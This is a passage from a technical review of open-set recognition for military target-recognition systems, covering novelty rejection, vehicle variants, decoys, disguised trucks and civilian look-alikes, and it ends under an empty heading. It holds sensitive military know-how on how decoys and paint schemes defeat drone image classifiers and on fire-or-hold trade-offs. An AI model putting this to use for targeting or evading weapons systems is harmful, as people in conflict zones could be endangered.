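
Later researchers have mostly accepted the hypothesis and tried to overcome the limitation it describes. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that methods using only familiar features consistently miss objects that are novel because they have new features. It also reports that modelling the parts of an image that the familiar features don't explain reduces these misses.

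Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) offer a partly different explanation in *COSTARR*. They argue that the network does contain some useful features, but its last layer suppresses them. Training gives small weights to features that do not help to tell library classes apart, and those may be the features that reveal an unknown object. If a blade activates a feature at a strength of 5 but the T-72's weight for it is 0.05, the feature adds only 0.25 to the T-72's raw score. Their method uses the features both before and after this weighting, and they report that it significantly outperforms earlier methods across several network designs. Tests that removed either set of features showed that the method needs both.

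The two explanations suggest different remedies. Only broader training can help if the network has no feature for a blade, but a better score might be enough if it has one and doesn't use it. Li and colleagues found that a few well-chosen directions greatly improve the Mahalanobis distance, which suggests that the network already contains at least some of the missing information.

### Do these methods answer the right question?

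Li and colleagues at New York University and Capital One presented a more general objection at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Methods based on the classifier's outputs measure whether the label is uncertain, and methods based on features measure whether the features are unusual. Li and colleagues argue that neither determines whether an object comes from outside the training distribution, which is what the user wants to know, and that small improvements to the scores cannot change this.

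Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class, so the network's output is rightly uncertain even though the photographs belong to the library. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the library images, the output scores separated them from unknown images with an AUROC of about 0.6. Networks also often accepted unknown images as known. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of library images, methods such as softmax, maximum logit, energy and entropy accepted over 60 percent of unknown images on average.

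The group also examined the usual remedies:

- Adding a feature distance to the softmax score helped on some networks and image collections, but not consistently.
- Averaging many networks measures how much they disagree, and that disagreement shrinks as library data accumulate. With unlimited library data the networks would all agree, even about an unknown type.
- Larger networks with broader training did better. Even the largest one left an error of more than 5 percent on unknown classes close to the ImageNet classes, which Li and colleagues consider impossible to remove with any score based on its features.

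Density models fail for a related reason. Suppose library objects follow N(0, 1) on some measurement and unknown objects follow N(2, 1). A perfect model of the library density rates objects at 2 and −2 as equally unusual, although the one at 2 is far more likely to be unknown, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model wrongly centred far below 0 rates larger measurements as more unusual and reaches 0.92, the best possible value. A more accurate model of the library can therefore be worse at detecting unknown types.

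Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, had already proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance results without some assumption about which unknown inputs matter. Li and colleagues instead attribute failures to training. They consider detection possible, since a dog is plainly different from a truck, but say that a classifier trained only on trucks and cars has no reason to learn the difference.

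The argument's logic is sound and matches the derivation of the ideal rule, which needs the density of the unknown types. Some of the evidence is weaker. Li and colleagues used a linear classifier, trained on both library and unknown features, to estimate the error that no method can remove. A more flexible classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot, so the true limit could be lower. One of their text experiments also counts sentence pairs from a second collection as unknown, although the same three labels apply to them. In the military case, this would mean treating a known vehicle in a new setting as unknown, even though a system that named it correctly would not be making a mistake. A method that answers the wrong question can still be useful if unknown objects tend to produce weak features, as they do under the familiarity hypothesis.

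*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a direct reply, shows that some apparent failures come from errors in the test. On a collection of scanned documents, one detector scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The network had been trained on the "unknown" class, memos, and images of memos were among the reference examples of familiar data. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and trained new networks, the score rose to 0.911. Anyone who sets aside a vehicle type to test rejection could make the same error by leaving its images in the reference library.

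The rest of Balachandran's results support Li and colleagues. In 19 tests without this error, a linear classifier that had labelled examples of both known and unknown inputs reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. Balachandran calls the two arguments complementary.

Both Li and colleagues and Dietterich and Guyer favour training on many more classes than the system has to name, though Li and colleagues consider this only a partial improvement. Their more direct remedy is an extra class for everything else, which works if its examples resemble the unknown types the system will meet.

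### Results on similar and dissimilar unknowns

How well each of these scores works depends heavily on how closely the unknown types resemble those in the library. Vaze and colleagues built two sets of 1,000 unknown classes each for testing an ImageNet classifier, an "easy" set and a "hard" set whose classes are closer to the library's. The table shows Dietterich and Guyer's 2022 AUROC results on these sets, which give a starting point for judging later claims.

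| Score | Easy unknowns | Hard unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Largest raw score | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Largest softmax output | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.635 | 0.515 |

The advantage of raw scores over softmax shrinks from about three points to one point on the hard set. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the underlying problem the "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently mistakes unknown classes for the library classes they resemble.

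By 2025, no method had a clear lead. Li and colleagues say the plain softmax score is still highly competitive on the more demanding tests. They also found that images a person would see as different from the known classes are not necessarily different to a network. Every output score performed at about chance level in rejecting photographs of striped textures, which show none of the ImageNet objects as such.

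Zhao and colleagues report better results than five other methods, including OpenMax, on three data sets, with half the classes in each treated as unknown. Their system adds random noise to the network's weights, measures how much the outputs change, and trains further classifiers on the inputs it has already rejected. But they chose its settings on validation data that included samples of the same unknown classes as the test. A system in the field would not have such samples, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would handle types that nobody has seen.

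Balachandran's 2026 results are the most informative on similar unknowns because the held-out classes were absent from training. On four types of document, the Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 and the nearest-neighbour score had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.92. A more elaborate detector, which switches off parts of the network and measures the response, did no better overall. On newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60, although a classifier with labelled examples reached 0.88.

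Balachandran also searched 24 standard pairs of known and unknown data for cases where a classifier given examples separates the two almost perfectly but the best detector scores below 0.65. Only one pair fitted, with CIFAR-100 as the library and the rather similar CIFAR-10 as the unknown images.

The Mahalanobis distance did well on documents and very badly in Dietterich and Guyer's experiments. This is probably because Balachandran adapted networks pretrained on large general collections, while several of Dietterich and Guyer's networks had learned only the six or ten classes in their library. A network trained only on the ten MSTAR vehicles is closer to Dietterich and Guyer's case, so its designers should not expect the document results to carry over, especially for an unknown tank that shares most of its features with a T-72.

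## Unseen variants of known vehicles

A tank that shares most but not all of its features with a T-72 may still be a T-72. Armies add armour, fit fuel drums and replace parts over the decades a tank stays in service, and no target library includes every resulting variant. Whether a system should identify such a variant or reject it depends on which versions its labels are meant to cover.

### When a variant is a new type

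Published radar experiments differ on whether a variant counts as the known type or as a separate target. In *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016), classifiers trained on four MSTAR types were tested on five versions of the T-72, with "T-72" as the correct label. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) still treats BMP-2s and T-72s with different serial numbers as version variants of one type. In contrast, *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO* (2021) presents the T-72s in a separate MSTAR collection as eight different targets, A04 to A64.

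In the terms used earlier, the same image of a T-72 with added armour counts as semantic shift if the labels distinguish between versions of the tank, and as covariate shift if all versions are labelled "T-72".

Suppose the library's T-72 images all show plain T-72s, and a developer tests the system on 100 images each of plain T-72s, T-72s with added armour and D7 bulldozers. The system labels 95 of the plain tanks, 70 of the armoured ones and 10 of the bulldozers "T-72", and it rejects everything else as novel. The scores depend on the label scheme:

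| Measure | "T-72" means any T-72 | "T-72" means a plain T-72 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration rate on library vehicles | 165 / 200 = 82.5% | 95 / 100 = 95% |
| False known acceptance rate | 10 / 100 = 10% | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| Accuracy on declared inputs | 165 / 175 = 94% | 95 / 175 = 54% |

The developer should consider loosening the novelty threshold if the label is broad, because the 30 refused armoured tanks are then mistakes, and tightening it if the label is narrow, because the mistakes are then the 70 accepted ones.

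The ideal rule for novelty rejection, which compares the density of unknown types with that of the library, changes in the same way. Suppose that at some set of features the density, weighted by how common the vehicles are, is 0.2 for plain T-72s, 1.0 for armoured T-72s and 0.05 for all other unknown types together. If accepting an unknown vehicle is four times as bad as refusing a known one, the system should refuse an object when the ratio of unknown to library density exceeds 0.25. With the broad label, the armoured tanks count towards the library and the ratio is 0.05 / 1.2, or about 0.04, so the system should name the object. With the narrow label, they count as unknown and the ratio is 1.05 / 0.2, or 5.25, so the system should refuse it.

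Ambiguity rejection also depends on the labels. Suppose a library holds two versions of the T-72 and one of the BMP-2. An image might get posteriors of 0.48 and 0.47 for the T-72 versions and 0.05 for the BMP-2. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would decline to name a version. But the two T-72 posteriors add up to 0.95, so if the library records which versions belong to which type, the system could still report a T-72 of uncertain version. Lang and colleagues (2024) used a hierarchy of labels in training for a similar reason. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *SmoothOperator* that the method works only where such a hierarchy exists, but military vehicles usually have one.

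How specific the labels should be depends on what the commander will do with them. If two armies in a war both operate T-72s, but in different versions, the label "T-72" does not separate friend from enemy. If the task is to find tanks among lorries, version labels mostly add cases where the system gives no label.

Some training methods favour accepting a variant as the known vehicle. The network in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) trains on pairs of altered copies of each radar image, with small rotations, added noise or randomly replaced pixels, and learns to give both copies similar features. The reasoning is that a change in operating conditions affects a few bright points but leaves the vehicle's overall structure unchanged. Added armour may often have a similar effect. If so, this training should help the network classify a T-72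 with added armour as a T-72, but it should also make that version harder to reject when the labels distinguish between versions.

### Vehicles with new serial numbers

An MSTAR serial number identifies one individual vehicle, and vehicles of the same type can differ in version and fittings. Wang, Virtue and Yu (2017), in *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification*, tested how much these differences matter. They trained networks on the ten MSTAR types, using one BMP-2 and one T-72, and included two other BMP-2s and two other T-72s in the test. The network had to assign every image to one of the ten types and was scored only on the type.

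Their improvement was to add a second penalty to the usual training. One version, center loss, penalises the squared distance between each image and the average of its type. Another, contrastive loss, pulls pairs of images of the same type together and pushes pairs of different types apart until the squared distance between them reaches a set margin. With a margin of 1, a pair of different types at a squared distance of 0.4 adds a penalty of 0.6, and a pair beyond 1 adds nothing. Both versions worked best on the raw scores.

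| Network | Accuracy on vehicles in training | Accuracy on new serial numbers |
|---|---|---|
| SPP, an earlier design | 90.5% | 84.1% |
| SPP with center loss | 96.2% | 89.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' network, ordinary training | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| The same with center loss | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| The same with contrastive loss | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The added penalty raised accuracy on the new vehicles in both designs. In the SPP network, it raised accuracy on the familiar vehicles just as much, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 6.4 points.

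The two columns are not directly comparable, because the familiar vehicles come from all ten types and the new ones from only two. For one network, which applied contrastive loss to the features instead of the raw scores, the published results for each type allow a fairer comparison. That network scored 92.2 percent on familiar vehicles and 92.6 percent on new ones, but the first figure is low because it recognised only 62 percent of images of the 2S1, a self-propelled gun. The results for the BMP-2 and T-72 alone imply that it named the two familiar vehicles correctly about 98 percent of the time, so its accuracy was about six points lower on new serial numbers.

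These networks are small by current standards, and the test included only four new vehicles. It also had no refusal option, so it does not show how many of the new vehicles a novelty test would have rejected. Wang and colleagues plotted the networks' outputs and found that, after the added training, outputs for vehicles with new serial numbers were more often close to those for the training images. If the labels name types, this reduces errors and probably also reduces needless refusals, but if they name versions, it makes new versions harder to notice.

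### A type that the library covers only in part

A library can also hold a type but lack it in the form or at the angle that the sensor meets. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested the effect of missing angles with ATRNet-STAR, a radar collection of 40 civilian vehicle models. The collection covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and a few special vehicles, seen at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The experiment had four steps:

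1. Divide the 40 types into four groups of ten.
2. For one group, train on 230 images per type, all at angle A. For the other 30 types, train on 115 images at angle A and 115 at angle B.
3. Test on images taken at angle B.
4. Repeat until every group has been the one with the gap.

Every type thus has the same number of training images, and only the angles differ. For comparison, Shaya used networks trained on all 40 types at angle A only. All figures are averages over three training runs.

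| Angles A and B | Accuracy when no type has images at B | Accuracy on the ten types missing at B | Accuracy on the 30 types present at B | Missing types' images given to the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

At the 45-degree gap, accuracy on the missing types was lower than if the library had held no images at that angle. In one group of ten, it fell to 2.7 percent. Shaya suggests that the network learns to associate the look of targets at that angle with the 30 types it has seen there. The errors support this. At the largest gap, 91 percent of the labels on missing types were wrong, and about 98 percent of those wrong labels named one of the 30 types present at that angle. If the wrong labels had been spread evenly over the other 39 types, about 77 percent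 would have done so.

Vehicle versions could plausibly cause the same problem. If all the BMP-2s in the library carried added armour and none of the T-72s did, a network might learn to treat added armour as a sign of a BMP-2 and mislabel a T-72 that has it. The ATRNet-STAR experiment did not test this.

The results are weaker evidence about rejection. The missing types were absent from the library at only one angle, so the correct output was always a type label. Shaya concludes that a gap in the library leads to a confident identification of the wrong vehicle, but the paper counts labels and reports no confidence scores. The wrong labels may have had low scores, in which case a threshold would have caught many of them. The main experiment also used only one network design and three pairs of angles.

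Shaya proposes a rule that doesn't require a better network. The system knows the angle of each image, so it can measure the gap in angle to the nearest library image of each candidate type. If the gap is large, it sends the image to an analyst. The rule has to check types the network did not choose, because a wrong label usually named a type with no gap. But if every type counts as a candidate, the rule will send all images at angle B to the analyst, because ten types are always missing there. A developer would have to restrict the candidates, and the network's ranking is unreliable here. The rule also can't help with new versions of a known type, because nothing recorded with an image shows that the tank has new armour.

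### Near-known unknowns

If the labels name versions, most unseen versions will be near-known unknowns, whose features lie close to those of a library type. Vaze and colleagues built tests for this case in *Open-Set Recognition*. They objected that earlier tests never defined what made a class new, so a system might be responding to incidental differences between image collections. They therefore used collections whose classes are all variants of one kind of thing, such as bird species, car models or aircraft variants.

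One study put 50 aircraft variants in the library and graded another 50 by how many labelled attributes they shared with the library variants. Using the classifier's largest raw score to detect unseen variants gave an AUROC of 0.907 for the least similar aircraft and 0.823 for the more similar ones.

Five years later, Bahavan and colleagues still found the similar aircraft harder. They compared four training methods, each with and without their own refinement, and four rejection scores. The best average AUROC was 0.870 on the less similar aircraft and 0.780 on the similar ones. They started from a differently pretrained network, so the drop from the earlier figures does not mean methods got worse. The best score also depended on the kind of unknown. With one leading training method, a recent score called PostMax was the best of the four on the less similar aircraft, at 0.863, but the worst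 on the similar ones, at 0.757. Plain softmax was best on the similar ones, at 0.780. A developer who chooses a score by testing it on tractors could therefore choose a poor one for tank variants.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, focus on the errors that worry users most, in which a model confidently assigns an unknown object to a similar known class. One of their examples is an unseen aircraft variant that looks like a C-47, the military transport based on the DC-3 airliner. A system that sends doubtful cases to a person will not send such an image if its confidence is high.

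Their measure, the high-confidence false known acceptance rate, is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts among those to which the classifier gives a confidence of at least 0.9. For example, if 30 of 100 unknown images reach 0.9, and the system accepts 21 of those and 5 of the other 70, the ordinary false known acceptance rate is 26 percent and the high-confidence rate is 21/30, or 70 percent. With photographs of birds, Chen and colleagues found an ordinary rate of 16.3 percent and a high-confidence rate of 44.2 percent for the same softmax classifier.

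They also found that stronger encoders (the pretrained networks that compute the features) do not remove the risk. When they replaced an older encoder, ResNet50, with the more capable DINOv2 on the aircraft photographs, the share of library aircraft that the softmax system both accepted and named correctly rose from 10.1 to 49.5 percent, but the high-confidence false acceptance rate also rose, from 48.4 to 86.9 percent. This further limits the argument that a good classifier is enough.

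The comparison does not prove that better encoders make the problem worse. The first system named so few aircraft correctly that it was nearly useless, and the two systems did not refuse the same share of library aircraft. The set of unknown images above 0.9 also changes with the encoder.

### Checking the evidence for one type

Chen and colleagues argue that a single score can show only whether an image looks familiar in general. Their method, EGUR-A, tests whether the particular type that the classifier has chosen has enough evidence behind it. It uses four checks on the features, each of which gives a strength between 0 and 1:

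- Support: how close the image is to the nearest training images of the chosen type.
- Uniqueness: whether those images are much closer than the nearest images of any other type.
- Local consistency: what share of the nearest training images belong to the chosen type.
- Prototype margin: how much closer the image is to the centre of the chosen type than to the next centre.

The local risk is 1 minus the weakest of the four strengths, so a good result on one check cannot make up for a bad result on another. A second number, the residual risk, rises with the part of the features that lies outside the library's main directions, a novelty score that Narasimhan and colleagues also used. The system adds the two with weights:

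risk = α × local risk + (1 − α) × residual risk

The method names the type if the risk is below a threshold. Both α and the threshold are set using only library images, with no examples of unknown types.

In a hypothetical example, the classifier labels two tanks as T-72s with high confidence, one ordinary and one with new armour. Support falls to zero at a distance of 2, so at a distance of 1.8 its strength is 1 − 1.8 / 2 = 0.1.

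| | Ordinary T-72 | Armoured T-72 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Uniqueness | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Local consistency | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Prototype margin | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Local risk | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Residual risk | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Combined risk, α = 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system names the ordinary T-72 but refuses to name the armoured one. The armoured tank's nearest neighbours are mostly T-72s, but its distance from them is close to the maximum allowed. Whether this refusal is correct depends on the label scheme, which the calculation does not include.

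Chen and colleagues tested the method on 50 known and 50 unknown aircraft variants, with thresholds set so that each method rejected 69.8 percent of known aircraft. Their method accepted 7.1 percent of the high-confidence unknown images, compared with 32.6 percent for softmax and 46.6 percent for the energy score. ViM, an existing score based mainly on the residual, accepted 9.7 percent.

The rejection rate makes these results hard to use. The system named only 27 percent of the known aircraft correctly, and few commanders would want a recognition system that gives no answer for seven in ten known vehicles. On car models, Chen and colleagues' method rejected 32 percent of the known cars and still accepted 38 percent of the high-confidence unknown ones.

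The measure also favours the new method somewhat, because it selects the unknown images with the highest softmax confidence, and a score that differs from softmax will tend to look better on them. Over all the unknown aircraft, the false known acceptance rates were much closer, at 8.8 percent for the new method, 11.6 percent for softmax and 7.8 percent for ViM. Chen and colleagues report that the residual risk alone, with no local checks, had a high-confidence rate of 7.0 percent on aircraft. The local checks mattered more on birds, where the rate was 33.8 percent for the residual alone and 19.8 percent for the full method. A developer with no examples of new tank versions cannot know in advance whether they will behave more like the aircraft or the birds.

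Chen and colleagues concede that their method cannot separate an unknown type from a known one when their features fully overlap. A T-72 with a new engine and an unchanged exterior might have its own entry in a version-level library, but its radar image may contain no reason to reject it as unknown. Developers who want version labels should therefore check that at least two versions can be distinguished in images from their sensor.

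## Decoys and disguised vehicles

A decoy T-72 is a near-known unknown by design, because its makers built it to resemble the tank. A real T-72 with a new engine may also look like the older version, but that is because nobody had a reason to change its exterior.

In the earlier distance example, Chow's rule and the distance test both accepted the decoy T-72. A distance threshold tight enough to reject it would also reject more than nine in ten real T-72s. Scores that detect novelty by the absence of familiar features, as the familiarity hypothesis describes, do no better against a decoy that has those features.

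### Adding decoys to the library

One response is to collect images of decoys and add "decoy T-72" to the library as a separate type. Suppose decoys are as common as real T-72s and BMP-2s. Suppose also that their patches average 6.95 by 3.55 metres, like the decoy in that example, and vary as much as those of real tanks. An object with those measurements now gets probabilities of 0.51 for a decoy, 0.48 for a T-72 and 0.01 for a BMP-2, so Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9 rejects it as ambiguous.

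The decoy is now a problem of ambiguity rather than novelty, and the system refuses to classify it. But the system also refuses to classify almost every real T-72, because their measurements overlap almost completely with the decoys'. It could still correctly report "T-72 or decoy T-72" with a probability of 0.99, much as it could report a T-72 of uncertain version, although a commander would want to know which it is.

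How well any system can tell real tanks from decoys depends on the total variation distance (TV) between their signatures. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of possible signatures, between the share of real tanks and the share of decoys whose signatures fall in the set. It is 0 if real tanks and decoys produce every signature equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same signature.

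Suppose a rule calls an object real when its signature falls in some set. Let P be the share of real tanks in that set and Q the share of decoys. The rule is wrong about 1 − P of the real tanks and Q of the decoys. With equal numbers of each, its error rate is

((1 − P) + Q) / 2 = (1 − (P − Q)) / 2

Since P − Q cannot exceed TV, no rule errs less often than

(1 − TV) / 2

| TV | Lowest possible error rate | Errors on 100 real tanks and 100 decoys |
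|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (1 − 0.9) / 2 = 5% | 10 |
| 0.2 | (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 40% | 80 |

At a distance of 0.2, even the best rule is only slightly better than tossing a coin, which would give about 100 errors. If one measurement follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of object, a distance of 0.9 means the averages are about 3.3 standard deviations apart, and a distance of 0.2 means they are about half a standard deviation apart. For the decoys in the radar example the distance is about 0.14, so every rule that uses only length and width is wrong at least 43 percent of the time.

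The option to decline can help with one sensor and not with another, even when the total variation distance between readings from real tanks and readings from decoys is the same. Suppose a sensor gives one of three readings. A fifth of real tanks give a reading that no decoy gives, a fifth of decoys give a reading that no real tank gives, and all other objects give the third reading. The distance is 0.2, and the system can label a fifth of all objects without error and decline the rest. Now suppose there are only two readings, and 60 percent of real tanks and 40 percent of decoys give the first. The distance is again 0.2, but if real tanks and decoys are equally common, every label has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong, so a system that requires 90 percent confidence declines every object.

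The formula also assumes equal numbers of T-72s and decoys. If only one object in ten is a decoy, a rule that calls everything a T-72 is wrong 10 percent of the time at any distance, but it detects no decoys. In the field, the share of decoys is usually as uncertain as the ratio of targets to confusers.

A library of old decoys gives limited protection against new ones. If the known decoys are poor copies that lie at a distance of 0.9 from the T-72 average, the system learns to label anything close to that average a real tank, and it will give a better copy the same label with high confidence.

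### What raises the distance

The distance between two sets of images depends on the objects and the sensor, and processing the images can lower it but never raise it. For instance, reducing an image to the object's length and width discards any difference in the pattern of bright spots. A network trained without decoys may also discard such differences. Adding decoys to the training images can teach the network to keep them, up to the limit set by the images.

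A developer can get some idea of the distance by training a classifier on both kinds of object. If it gets 25 percent of a large, balanced set of new images wrong, the distance must be at least 0.5, because the formula doesn't allow such a low error rate at a smaller distance. A classifier that does no better than chance is weaker evidence that the distance is small, because another classifier might find a difference that the first one missed.

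When the images contain too little difference, only new information can help. A second kind of sensor responds to other physical properties, and an object that matches a tank in one may not match it in another. Suppose a radar measurement separates the averages of real tanks and decoys by half a standard deviation and an infrared measurement separates them by three. If the two measurements vary independently within each kind of object, the combined separation is

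√(0.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.04

standard deviations. The distance rises from 0.2 to 0.87, and the lowest possible error rate falls from 40 percent to about 6. The infrared measurement supplies nearly all of the gain. If it also separated the averages by only half a standard deviation, the distance would be about 0.28 and the best rule would still err 36 percent of the time.

The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research organisation, reports that decoys closely resemble genuine systems at operational ranges. Drone operators in Ukraine have responded by checking an object with several sensors, studying its behaviour and comparing it with databases.

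### The mock F-16 and the Patriot decoys

On 26 January 2026 a Russian drone hit what looked like a Ukrainian F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine, some 200 kilometres behind the front. According to SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026), open-source analysts and Rubicon, the Russian unit that flew the drone, described the aircraft as a mock-up. Rubicon said it was used to train technical crews, but one online analyst said a Ukrainian volunteer group had made it from plywood as a decoy. UNITED24 Media (2026), a Ukrainian outlet, reported that it was used for both training and deception.

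The drone, a BM-35, had a video feed, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026) describes it as a first-person-view drone, which an operator steers by watching the picture. None of the three outlets reports that recognition software chose the target, so if the mock-up deceived anyone, it deceived people rather than software. It is also unclear whether the crew thought the aircraft was real, because Rubicon called it a mock-up when it posted the video. Euromaidan Press points out that the footage showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape, so at least someone with time to study the images could have told the mock-up from a real F-16.

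Time and image quality matter in the same way for decoys of the Patriot, an American air defence system. In an article for the Modern War Institute, two US Army officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, write that Russian analysts often have to work from low-resolution drone video, partly because air defences threaten the better surveillance drones. In poor video, a copy that would fail close inspection can pass for a real launcher. Analysts sometimes identify the decoy when they study the footage more closely after the drone has struck.

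Here too, the deception is aimed at human analysts. Alexander and Burlison's evidence that it succeeds is indirect. By May 2025 Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year they claimed as many as five more, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them. Decoys could explain the discrepancy, but so could exaggerated claims or repeated strikes on parts of the same battery. The article opens with a strike on a decoy radar but gives no date or exact location.

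### Decoy drones on the radar

Russia sends thousands of decoy drones into Ukraine. In October 2025, the Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said that about 60 percent of the attacking drones were Shahed-type strike drones and the other 40 percent were decoys (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) gives official figures of 5,131 drones for December, of which 3,065 were strike drones and 2,066, again about 40 percent, were decoys. The mix varies from one attack to the next. On 5 and 6 December, only 300 of the 653 drones were strike drones.

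Radar cannot tell armed drones from unarmed ones. Ukrinform's summary of an Associated Press investigation from late 2024 quotes Ihnat as saying that a drone is "just a point on the radar", with a speed, a direction and an altitude. If both kinds produce the same values for these equally often, the distance between their signatures is 0 and no software can sort them from radar data alone. In that case, every track in December had about a 60 percent chance of being a strike drone, whatever the radar showed.

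A refusal to name the type does little to help the defenders, who must still decide whether to fire. Suppose firing at a decoy has a loss of 1 and ignoring a strike drone has a loss of m. If the probability that the target is a decoy is 0.4, the expected loss is 0.4 from firing and 0.6 × m from ignoring, so firing is better whenever m is above about 0.67. Even in the raid of 5 and 6 December, when most of the drones were decoys, firing was better if m was above 1.2. A strike drone that gets through can kill people, so m is much larger than that, and the Associated Press investigation found that Ukraine could not risk letting anything through. Decoys are meant to make ammunition scarce, which increases the loss from each shot.

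These decoys work even if nobody misidentifies them. The defenders know that many of the drones are decoys, but they can't be sure which, so they fire anyway, and they have to decide under time pressure. Anokhin notes that some decoys carry small munitions, and Ihnat warned that they can carry explosives. Even a system that labelled every decoy correctly would therefore leave the defenders unsure which ones they could ignore.

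### A known vehicle that looks unfamiliar

Disguise can also make a real vehicle of a library type look unlike anything in the library. This is covariate shift, and a novelty rejector may flag a disguised truck as novel, just as the distance test rejected the T-72 partly hidden by trees.

The effect of a rejection depends on how the rest of the system handles it. Suppose a drone's software examines 10 disguised military trucks and 50 civilian vehicles of types outside its library, and rejects 9 of the trucks and 45 of the civilian vehicles as unknown. If it records every rejection as "no target", the nine trucks disappear from the operator's screen and their disguise has worked. If it records every rejection as "target", it marks 45 civilian vehicles for attack. The rejection alone doesn't distinguish the two groups, so the software should report "vehicle, type unknown" and pass the image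 to a person. Holding fire in the meantime is reasonable, but it doesn't replace that review.

Novelty rejection can flag only what the detector passes on. If a disguise makes the detector miss a truck, the classifier never receives an image of it, so there is no rejection to review.

### Striped trucks

Since late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers have published pictures of Russian military trucks in Ukraine painted with bold black-and-white patterns. The patterns' stated purpose is to confuse the guidance of Ukrainian drones, particularly the American-made Hornet, which uses image recognition. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* quotes Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, who says that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution" for a classifier but that a person can easily see through it.

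The painted trucks are well documented, but the effect of the paint is not. Neither RFE/RL nor The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* reports a case in which a drone failed to find or hit a truck because of its paint. The best evidence that such disguises can work concerns aircraft. Russia began placing old tyres on the wings of parked bombers in 2023. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said, without giving error rates, that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

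Several specialists doubt that the paint gives much protection. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, quotes the researcher Branka Marijan, who says that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones. Paint does not change the heat of an engine, so it would do little against a system that relies mainly on the thermal image. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, adds that the paint's effect depends on how the drone combines its sensors and on whether the paint reduces the heat signature. One of the Russian bloggers also expected no effect on modern algorithms. The War Zone notes that the stripes make the trucks far more conspicuous to people, and that developers could train a drone to look for the patterns.

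It is therefore unconfirmed whether the paint has deceived any machine. The Ukrainian site Defence Express, cited in Aktuálně.cz's *Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry?*, expects it to have minimal effect on a human operator, who might not even notice the stripes on a thermal camera. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike, and Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* reported in July 2026 that every drone still needed at least one operator.

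Human control does not remove the risk, however. RFE/RL describes a Hornet attack in which the operator selects an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack. This could allow one person to supervise several drones. An operator who depends on the software's flags may never look at a truck that the software did not flag, even if a person would easily recognize it. The War Zone likewise presumes that the paint is meant for when a drone searches on its own.

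Ukrainian developers can respond by adding striped trucks to the training images. According to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an Economist article, any one pattern should lose its advantage once it is common enough to appear in the training data. But Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

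## Civilian look-alikes

Unlike decoys, civilian vehicles are not designed to look like military targets, so most should be easier to tell from a military type than a good decoy is. Developers can also photograph them in advance. But there are a great many civilian vehicles, and some have a lot in common with military ones. A mobile missile launcher, for example, is a heavy truck that carries a missile, so a long fuel truck can have much the same outline.

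The 1991 search for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers is a well-documented case of other vehicles being mistaken for military targets. Coalition aircraft reported hitting 100 launchers. The US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* cites an American survey of the air war, which noted that most of these strikes, and possibly all, appeared to have involved decoys, other vehicles or objects with Scud-like signatures. Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that many of the supposed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles. Neither account attributes the mistakes to recognition software, so they appear to have been human errors. It is unclear how many of the trucks were civilian. Human Rights Watch's *Needless Deaths in the Gulf War* (1991) lists attacks on Jordanian civilian oil tankers, including a convoy of four, but the crews may not have mistaken them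 for launchers.

### How many reports would be wrong

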